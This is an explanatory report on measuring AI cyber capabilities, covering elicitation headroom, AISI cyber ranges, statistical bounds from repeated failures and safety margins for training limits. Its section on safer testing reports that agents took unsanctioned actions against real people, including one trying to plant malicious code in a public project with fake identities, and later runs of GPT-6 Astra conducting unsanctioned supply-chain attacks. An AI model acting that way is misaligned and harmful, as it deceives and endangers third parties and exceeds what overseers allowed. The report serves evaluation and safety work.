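Ordinary users may also get less out of an agent than it can do because they ask for less. Researchers could study this by comparing usage records with test results. In *How are AI Agents used?*, AISI analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out which tasks agents perform. A list of tools can show the kinds of work people want agents to do, but comparing autonomy would also require data on how long the tasks people hand over are and how often they step in.

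Usage logs are easy to compare incorrectly with time horizons, because a log records how long an agent worked, while a time horizon refers to how long a person would have needed. For example, an agent that works alone for 30 minutes might finish a job that takes a person four hours. A researcher who compared those 30 minutes with a four-hour time horizon would conclude that the user had granted an eighth of the possible autonomy, although the job was as long as the horizon allows.

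Averages are also misleading because most everyday jobs are short. If 99.9% of ten million sessions lasted less than an hour, the typical session would be brief, but 10,000 sessions would still last an hour or more. Those longer sessions matter more for estimating what the most ambitious users can achieve.

People may limit an agent for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as wanting to approve anything that can't be undone or distrusting the results. The operators in the espionage campaign made the most important decisions themselves, even though the model did most of the work between those decisions. Usage records therefore give a lower bound on what a frozen model can do. Real use can grow as people become willing to delegate more, even if the scaffold doesn't improve. That growth adds to headroom only once users get results that no test has already recorded.

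### How safer testing affects the measured ceiling

Testers can narrow the gap with real use by giving agents the tools an attacker would have. AISI therefore allowed agents to use the open internet in cyber tests, until an incident in July 2026 showed that this was dangerous.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

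AISI set the agents a task and switched off the developers' cyber filters, but the agents chose their own methods, with no attacker directing them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

The incident is evidence that laboratory tests can both understate and overstate what agents achieve in real use. With open internet access, agents found approaches that a sealed test would have missed, including deceiving people. But the attempts failed, partly because real people were suspicious. AISI notes that several attempts nearly succeeded and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

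The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Another agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the usual formulas for repeated attempts don't apply. A group of real attackers could benefit from the same kind of sharing.

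AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI then resumed most of its evaluation work. Other testers had similar problems, including Irregular in a CTF evaluation on 29 July. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI plans to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests to give its models internet access.

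#### What the restrictions change

Restricting an agent's internet access can make its score less accurate or more accurate. The score will be too low if the agent can't download a tool that any attacker could use, but it will be a better measure of skill if the agent can't look up a published solution. Blocking contact with outsiders makes the agent solve the intended task, but it also prevents testers from seeing whether the agent could have succeeded by deceiving someone.

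Suppose an agent scores 60% with open internet access, but 5 of those points come from published solutions, so its real skill with an attacker's tools is 55%. If restricting access removes the published solutions but also blocks useful tools worth 8 points, the score falls to 47%. The restricted score is then 8 points too low, a larger error than the 5 points by which the open score was too high.

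C(measured) can therefore fall while the best result an attacker could get stays the same. Headroom measured from the restricted score will look larger, even though nobody has found a better scaffold. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare, since a new model might score lower than an old one only because it was tested under stricter rules.

Testers can correct for this by running some older frozen models under both sets of rules, as long as they can contain the agents in the open version. They can also give agents offline copies of common tools and documentation, and replace real outsiders with simulated ones. In September, AISI reported a test with simulated outsiders in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulated people may be easier or harder to fool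 than real ones, and an agent may recognise that the setting is artificial.

AISI published its Zero Energy result two months after it announced the new, stricter controls, so the controls have not stopped it from reporting complete successes. But the result is weak evidence about how much they reduce the model's performance, because measuring that would require a cyber range that the model solves only some of the time.

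### Published studies lag behind current models

Most people learn about AI's abilities from published studies rather than their own tests. These studies often use models that were already behind the best available, which adds another gap between laboratory results and real use.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in published papers with the best ones available at the time. From 112,303 search results, it identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, in fields covering medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It made the comparison for 12,668 of these papers using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

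The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a test date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for many of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That figure doesn't rely on estimated dates, but it covers about 6% of the papers, and researchers who report their test dates may also be more likely to use current models. Published studies tend to lag by either figure, but the typical size of the lag is uncertain.

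#### Why the lag is not headroom

Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem the "publication elicitation gap". It has three parts:

- the tested model is older than the best one available
- the researchers chose a weaker version when a stronger one from the same family was available
- the researchers didn't report how they ran the model, such as whether it could use tools or reason before answering

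The first two parts concern the choice of model, and only the third concerns elicitation. The 10.45 points are the gap between two models' index scores, so they don't show what the tested model could have done in a better scaffold. Weak elicitation matters when a reader takes the paper's result as the limit of what AI can do. Readers often can't check for it, because only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off.

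In a hypothetical paper, an old, small model scores 40% without tools. The same model would score 52% with tools. A larger model from the same family would score 65% with those tools, and today's best model would score 80%. The paper's result is 40 points below the current best, but only 12 of those points are headroom, and the other 28 come from using different models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small losses could multiply. If each of nine features of a test preserves 90% of a model's performance, the nine together preserve 0.9^9, or 39%. With example figures drawn partly from published coding scores, they get a combined result of about 12%. Several of the steps also change the model, so this isn't an estimate of headroom either. The "scaffold" step, for instance, keeps 53% of the performance but also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also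 note that the features are not independent, since strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The audit is useful here mainly as a warning about broad claims. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Someone who finds a published claim that AI can't do a task should first check which model the researchers used and how they ran it. The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because nobody reran the experiments with better models, and its five fields don't include cybersecurity.

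### Is there a large overhang?

Researchers sometimes call the unused capability of existing models an overhang. Some expect people to keep finding large gains in old models, while others think commercial pressure has already led people to find most of them.

#### The case for a large overhang

Those who expect a large overhang point out that people discovered many uses of earlier language models only after their release, as they learned to write better prompts and build better software. Few people predicted these methods, so the fact that nobody can name the next improvement is weak evidence that none will come.

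Companies also have little reason to study a model thoroughly. They earn more by training the next one, and most researchers move on when it appears. A halt on training would change this, because engineers who now work on new models could spend years improving how people use the old ones. Improvement might therefore be faster during a halt than before it.

Companies have worked hard on coding agents, which bring in a great deal of money. Far fewer people have worked on agents for long, untidy jobs where success is hard to check. A network attack that lasts for weeks and involves real people is more like those jobs than like fixing a bug.

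#### The case for a small overhang

The opposing argument is that companies can make money from better coding agents, so if a simple scaffold change made an agent much better, one of them would probably have found it and sold it. Two results support this view. METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, and Liu and Han's tests showed only a small difference between well-built scaffolds.

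AI companies also use reinforcement learning to draw out skills during training. This works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, so models may already be close to their limit on those tasks. One could then estimate the overhang on untidy tasks by assuming that better elicitation would at most raise performance to the level seen on similar tasks in training. For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of well-specified tasks and 50% of untidy ones, the overhang would be up to 30 percentage points. This is a rough bound, because nobody knows exactly which tasks are similar enough, and models might still have room to improve on the trained tasks.

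Sceptics add that many failures look like a lack of understanding, which no scaffold can fully repair. They also propose running the best model from 18 months ago in today's best scaffold. If overhangs are large, it should come close to today's level. The Zero Energy results fit the sceptics' view, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range and GPT-6 Astra always did, but an expert team might still find a scaffold in which the older model succeeds.

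#### Where the two views differ

Estimates of headroom differ partly because they start from different baselines. Companies under commercial pressure could have already found most of a model's capability while published tests still miss much of it. Headroom would then be large when measured from a cautious laboratory score but small when measured from the best private agent. The larger figure applies to anyone who relies on public test results, whether or not a company or a state has already reached that level of capability.

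The evidence for a small overhang comes mainly from programming, where customers pay for improvements and tests show clearly whether the code works. Finding flaws in software is similar, and security companies have good reason to make AI better at it. Staying hidden in a defended network for weeks is much less like programming, so a large overhang is more plausible there. Nobody has measured that overhang directly, so this judgement is based on the incentives and the few documented cases.

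Reinforcement learning may have reduced how much scaffolds can improve each new model's performance. If a halt on training new models also prevented further training of existing ones, later gains would have to come from scaffolds, computing time and human help.

Researchers would learn much more about the overhang by carefully searching older models than by arguing further. They would also find the methods needed to use the overhang, many of which would probably work on newer models too.

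## How reliable the estimates are for cyber tasks

An upper bound on a frozen model is reliable if later work on the same model stays within it. Suppose a tester claims in March that nobody will get a certain model past 60% on a set of cyber tasks before the end of the year. If someone gets the model to 65% by December, the bound was too low. Scores from newer models don't count. Lower bounds rarely need this check, because a model that solved a task without cheating has already shown that it can.

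Few people have published bounds that can be checked this way, with a named model version, a stated effort and an end date. Testers more often publish a low score or a sentence about what the model failed to do, and a back-test has to treat those results as bounds. This holds most testers to a stronger claim than they intended, but readers often treat low scores as bounds too.

### Retests of the same model

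In six cases, an early result for a named model can be compared with another result for the same model.

| Model | Result treated as a bound | Other result | Did the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Low scores on Meta's memory-flaw tests | Much higher scores in Naptime | No |
| GPT-4o | Half of the usable InterCode tasks | Nearly all of them in a better scaffold | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% on Cybench | 87.2% on Cybench | No, mainly because of refusals |
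| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | Too close to tell |
| GPT-6 Astra | No success against fully hardened targets | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Depends on what "hardened" means |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "High" cyber capability, not "Critical" | No success on Zero Energy | Yes, in this one test |

GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score rose the most, but better elicitation doesn't explain the rise. When Kassianik and colleagues first ran the model, it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, so its score of 9.4% gave no evidence of a limit on its skill. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2%. Verification may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI's systems could also have changed between the two runs, and a smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Treating 9.4% as a ceiling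 would have been wrong by 78 points, an error that checking the number of refusals could have prevented.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news, and in three of ten according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which cites a later AISI report. This difference of one success could easily be chance.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because its results against hardened targets seem to conflict. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. However, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI treats as a hardened target, in all 11 runs that finished. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but Thesis9 notes that it is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems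 or real users. Irregular's toughest targets may have had better protection. Testers could avoid this ambiguity by listing the defences a model failed to overcome instead of just calling a target "hardened".

Only OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" but not "Critical" for cyber capability looks like an upper bound that testing has not exceeded. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of that, and Sol never solved it. But AISI says that different prompting might have helped Sol, so nobody has yet tried hard to exceed this bound.

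We can't calculate a failure rate from these six cases. Researchers tend to write about an old model when they have beaten its score, and seldom when they have tried and failed, so bounds that held are probably missing from the record. The cases do show that a low first score on a cyber task can be wrong by a wide margin, sometimes for reasons as simple as a missing debugger or a refusal.

### Results from newer models and checkpoints

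Newer models have overtaken many more cyber results, and much faster. These cases show how quickly claims about AI in general go out of date, but they are not evidence of headroom in any frozen model.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from surveying a company network to taking it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Its performance was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more. The results therefore give a lower bound on the model's performance but no basis for estimating an upper bound.

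If a model needs 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, a test capped at 10 million will show zero completions. AISI ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens, so their failure to finish is, on its own, weak evidence that they can't. The number of steps they completed is a better guide to their ability.

The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April did not solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights). It solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

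A new checkpoint has different weights, so strictly speaking it is a different model. These results would have invalidated a bound on "Mythos Preview", which had kept the same product name, but not a bound on the April checkpoint.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. If both checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the newer one would get all three successes there about 11% of the time if the two were equally good. Either result alone could be luck, but together they make a real improvement likely.

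*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at RAND, a policy research organisation. In an earlier RAND experiment, human participants with help from 2025 AI models almost never solved the harder challenges. When the researchers gave the same CTFs to Claude Code with newer models, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Both the model and the way of using it had changed, so the result can't show how much a better scaffold would have helped the 2025 models. Rerunning those models in Claude Code would have shown this.

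### Why cyberattack is an unusual case

Upper bounds are especially unreliable for cyber tasks because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. A program crashes, a password is accepted or a protected file opens. An agent can therefore try many ideas and keep the one that succeeds, even if most are bad. On Cybench, most models stopped solving more challenges after about 50 tool calls in one attempt, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving them after more than 800.

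Many targets are also easy to copy, so an attacker can practise in private and reset the copy after each failure. The owner of the real system sees nothing until the attacker has a working method. Other dangerous projects are slower to repeat. An amateur trying to grow a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and then needs new materials.

People also have strong reasons to improve cyber agents, because criminals can make money from attacks, governments want intelligence, and companies pay to have their defences tested. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin profits from such agents, but the claim fits the high scores that others have published.

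The same features make lower bounds more trustworthy. If an agent's answer contains the hidden string, the tester doesn't have to judge whether the answer is good and only needs to check that the agent didn't cheat.

#### Extra budget in attack and defence

If search helps because answers are easy to check, extra spending should help less where an agent can't tell whether it is on the right track. Kassianik and colleagues tested this by comparing Cybench with their log-search investigations, 31 questions from a set called Boss of the SOC. They replayed each run with a cap of $0.80 and compared the result with the full run. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

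| Model | Attack: score at $0.80 | Attack: gain from full budget | Defence: score at $0.80 | Defence: gain from full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.6 points (0 to 6.0) | 74.1% | 6.9 points (1.6 to 13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 18.8 points (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% | 2.6 points (0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% | 0 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | Not measurable | 73.8% | 4.0 points (0 to 9.6) |

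DeepSeek v4 Pro had a spending cap of only $0.75 on the attack tasks, so its full run couldn't show any gain from spending more than $0.80. Across the other three models, the extra money added an average of 10.6 points in attack and 3.2 in defence.

The average covers mixed results, however. GPT-5.5 gained more in defence than in attack. It had little room to improve on Cybench, as did Opus 4.8 on the defensive questions. DeepSeek v4 Flash gives the cleanest comparison because it started at about 75% on both. Its attack score rose, but the 0.9 points it gained when the researchers doubled its defensive budget could be chance, since the interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9.

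Kassianik and colleagues explain that spending more on a CTF lets the agent explore longer and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, the extra money often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the key evidence. The defensive scores may also be flat because the models have memorized some answers, which a larger budget can't improve. Without any tools, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%, probably in part because the questions are old and public.

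The comparison is therefore moderate evidence that a bound from a cheap test will fail sooner for attack than for defence. It doesn't show that attackers will outpace defenders, because defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attack, and that work is a search task much like a CTF.

### What a row of failures allows

Even a perfectly chosen scaffold leaves a statistical problem, because testers make few attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

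p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. If an attacker then makes m attempts at that highest plausible rate, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
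| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst case consistent with the data, not the most likely one. It still shows that a tester needs many more tries than an attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 5,800 failures in a row, or 58 for each of the attacker's tries.

The Decoder reports that one 100-million-token attempt at an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At those prices, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $8,500 with Claude or $119 with DeepSeek. The tester's 5,800 attempts would cost nearly $500,000 with Claude or about $6,900 with DeepSeek. Few testers spend half a million dollars on one task and one model, though a government could afford to.

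AISI's April results on The Last Ones show how little a handful of runs can establish. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex each had five runs with the full 100 million tokens, and no run completed the attack. Their true success rates could have been as high as 45%, above the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five runs about 17% of the time. Testers should therefore also count completed steps, which separate the models better than completed attacks do.

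Pooling several tasks doesn't solve the problem. AISI compared open and closed models on its narrow cyber tasks using five attempts per task. Suppose a model fails every attempt at ten of the tasks. Those fifty failures limit its average success rate to 5.8%, but if nine of the tasks are impossible, it could still have a 45% success rate on the tenth, which may be the only one an attacker needs.

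The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate. A rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But if the model is equally likely to have a 2% success rate or to be unable to do the task at all, the average rate is still 1%, while the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls to 43%. When attempts share a weakness like this, repetition is less useful to an attacker, and a tester's repeated failures are less informative. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formulas predict.

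### What GPT-5.6 Sol's zero shows

The clearest recent failure to which these ideas apply comes from Zero Energy, a simulation of the office network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In AISI's tests, both Astra models solved it in every completed run and Sol never did.

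The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more often than Sol is strong. Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its zero successes imply a rate of at most 22%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, and refusals probably can't either, since AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

Sol's failure is also more informative because the two Astra models succeeded, which proved that a route into the network existed. AISI hadn't planted one, so if every model had failed, the network might have had no usable flaw. The set-up error also gave the models a head start, and a model that fails with a head start would probably fail without one.

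None of this puts a firm limit on what people could get from a frozen copy of Sol. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If Sol needed four times as much time and money as GPT-6 Astra, a run would take about a week and cost roughly $1,700. A criminal group could easily afford that, even though it would be a long test for a laboratory to run.

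A single obstacle could also explain the zero. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at nine of them and 1% of the time at the last. It completes the attack in about 0.4% of attempts, so 12 attempts would almost always produce no success. If someone built a tool that made the last step reliable, the rate would rise to about 39%. Mythos Preview may have failed on Cooling Tower for this reason. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its zero was not evidence that it lacked the skill to attack industrial equipment.

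AISI observed that the Astra models treated Zero Energy as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. Sol's headroom may depend on why it didn't succeed in the same way. If it never tried this approach, a scaffold with instructions to do so might help a lot. If it tried but its hypotheses were poor, better instructions would probably help less.

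AISI could learn more by giving Sol the correct results for some steps and seeing which other steps it still fails. The next version of AISI's range will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it. Running Sol on both would show whether it struggles to break in, to move around the network, or both.

The present evidence shows only that Sol had a low success rate on one network, in AISI's set-up and within AISI's budget, with no internet access. Sol might find flaws in other networks with equally good defences, and an attacker can choose which network to target.

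### Grading the bounds by task type

The bounds are more reliable for some cyber tasks than for others. The grades below rate their reliability for the strongest models with published results, based on how many tests exist, whether models can still score higher on them, and how closely the tests resemble the real activity.

| Task type | Lower bound | Upper bound | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
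| Capture-the-flag tasks | Strong | None | Leading models solve nearly all public tasks |
| Vulnerability discovery | Strong | None | Nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software |
| Exploit writing | Strong | Weak | Tests with recent flaws still have room |
| Multi-step intrusion | Strong without active defenders | None | The best models solve the hardest range every time |
| Industrial systems | Weak | None | The evidence comes from one range and few runs |

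**Capture-the-flag tasks.** GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench at an average cost of $1.16 per solution, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 86.3%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 of the company's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once. When a test is nearly solved, two models can tie even if one is much stronger. Such ties can't settle whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, which sceptics cited by Epoch AI doubted because GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks. AISI's expert tasks were further from being solved in April, when Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

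**Vulnerability discovery.** On Irregular's single-skill tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder suite, FrontierCyber, so scores on that suite still had plenty of room to rise when Irregular tested it. But Irregular also found that Sol could discover and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. Real software has no complete list of flaws to score against. If an agent finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw, or the program may have had none it could use. Testers can therefore prove that an agent finds flaws but can't measure what share it misses.

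**Exploit writing.** Here the agent must turn a flaw it already knows about into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench measures this skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, so the benchmark can't measure any further improvement. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a separate test called ExploitGym.

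The fall from 100% to 39% could mean that the model remembered older flaws from its training, that the recent flaws are harder to exploit, or both. Scores near 40% at least leave room for a better scaffold to raise them, but they support only a weak upper bound for the budget and scaffold that produced them. If testers keep replacing the flaws with newer ones, they will also need to rerun old frozen models to tell whether a change in score came from the model or the tasks.

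**Multi-step intrusion.** The Astra models' results on Zero Energy leave no room to measure a higher success rate, although a better scaffold could still make the models faster or cheaper. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". For Sol, the same range gives the weak conditional bound discussed above. Sol's result was less extreme on Irregular's longer scenarios, where it solved seven of 11.

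Skill at avoiding detection seems to lag behind skill at finding flaws. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better than Sol at finding flaws. These tasks matter because AISI's ranges had no security team, so a model that succeeded there might still be detected on a live network. Evasion is also one of the few areas where testers could still measure a large gain from better scaffolding in either model.

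**Industrial systems.** The evidence here comes mainly from Cooling Tower, because Zero Energy, despite its name, doesn't simulate an energy company's equipment. monkfrom.earth reports that GPT-5.5 had no successful run on Cooling Tower's seven steps. According to The Decoder, the newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to solve it. That checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Real industrial sites also use many kinds of equipment, so failure on one simulated site would be poor evidence that a model can't attack another.

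## Turning an estimate into a safety margin

A company or government that wants to act before a model becomes dangerous has to choose the test score at which it will act. If it waits until the measured score reaches the danger threshold, it will act too late whenever the testers missed something or someone later builds a better scaffold. The safety margin is the distance it keeps below the threshold to allow for this. The rule is to act when

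S + M ≥ T

where S is the measured score, T is the score at which the model would be dangerous, and M is the margin. If the margin only has to cover later elicitation, M is the headroom H(e, t) for the effort and period that worry the decision-maker.

### How effort and time change the decision

The invented model used earlier to define headroom scored 40% on a set of cyber tasks. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 60%.

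| Who might improve the agent | Period | Margin | Act once the score reaches | Decision at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer for a week | Six months | 4 points | 56% | Wait |
| One engineer for a week | Two years | 12 points | 48% | Wait |
| Ten specialists for six months | Six months | 21 points | 39% | Act |
| Ten specialists for six months | Two years | 35 points | 25% | Act |

Two officials can agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether to act, because one is thinking of hobbyists and the other of a state.

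A margin in percentage points doesn't carry over to other thresholds. Attackers who can retry many times might be dangerous with a success rate of only 5%, and subtracting 35 points from that would put the trigger below zero. Expressing the margin as a ratio of odds works better. Going from 40% to 75% multiplies the odds of success by 4.5. Dividing the odds at 5% by 4.5 gives a trigger of about 1.2%, and a model with that success rate would usually fail every attempt in a test of ten.

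Headroom is also uncertain, so the decision-maker has to choose how much of the forecast to cover. Suppose that acting costs K, that failing to act before a model becomes dangerous costs L, and that acting in time prevents the whole loss. If p is the chance that the model will cross the threshold, acting is worthwhile when

p > K / L

If L is 20 times K, a 5% chance of the loss is enough to justify a halt, so the margin should be the gain that the forecast has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the forecast has a median of 12 points and a 5% chance of more than 30, M is 30 points and the trigger is 30%, instead of the 48% that the median would give. Anyone who thinks the loss would be smaller or a halt would be worse will choose a smaller margin from the same forecast.

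For a halt on training, the margin has to last as long as the halt, because people will keep improving agents that use the strongest permitted model. It also has to cover progress between tests, because if developers test only at long intervals during training, a model could pass both the trigger and the danger threshold before anyone measures it.

### Expressing gains as training compute

Rules on training often use computing power as their yardstick, so it helps to put gains from scaffolding in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this with the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They took a model trained with an amount of computing C, measured its score with an improvement added, and estimated the computing C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Then

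CEG = C′ / C

If a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without it would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5.

Often no plain model exactly matches the improved model's score, so the researchers assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If R times as much compute adds g points, an improvement that adds x points has a CEG of R^(x/g). For example, a better way of training a program to check mathematical answers added 8 points, while 200 times the training compute added 20, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

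Davidson and colleagues calculated CEGs from other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own. They found that most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

| Improvement | CEG | Running cost, compared with the plain model | Any further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times | No |
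| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times | No |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times | No |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times | Yes |
| Toolformer, a model taught to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on some benchmarks | The same | Yes |

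Strictly, only improvements made without further training count as headroom. In the LATS case, GPT-3.5 running in the agent scored higher than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and the researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Companies now train models to reason at length and use tools, so adding the old gains to a current model's score would count the same improvement twice. Davidson and colleagues also warn that people who invent a technique may report the benchmarks on which it looks best. A CEG can also be high because extra training barely helps on a benchmark, which makes a modest improvement look equivalent to a very large amount of compute.

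CEG also has no meaningful value when a cyber agent is compared with a bare model, because a bare model can't run commands and no amount of training compute would let it break into a server on its own. The researchers suggest comparing two agent designs instead. A tester could ask how much more training compute a model in a simple loop would need to match a smaller model in a specialist scaffold.

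#### Why the gains don't simply multiply

If six techniques each had a CEG of 5, multiplying their CEGs would give 5^6, or more than 15,000. Davidson and colleagues think this is far too high for techniques that help with the same task. Two techniques may correct the same mistakes. If careful reasoning already prevents most of a model's arithmetic errors, a calculator has few left to fix. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to measure this overlap.

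One case from Davidson and colleagues shows how small the combined gain from several techniques can be. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two of the techniques produced most of the increase, and three of the six lowered the rate slightly. Davidson and colleagues put the combined CEG at about 6.

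The value of a technique also depends on the benchmark. Minerva, a mathematics model, improved when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. This voting multiplied the estimated CEG from its specialised training by 1.2 on a set of school mathematics problems and by about 700 on a harder set. The researchers found some of these estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line assumption. Someone setting a margin should therefore measure the combined scaffold on the tasks that matter, because a list of separate gains could be off by orders of magnitude.

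### Training limits and extra inference

MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement, centered on compute thresholds, to halt the development of superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22. The limits would not cover what people do with a finished model, so their value depends on how far extra inference can replace training.

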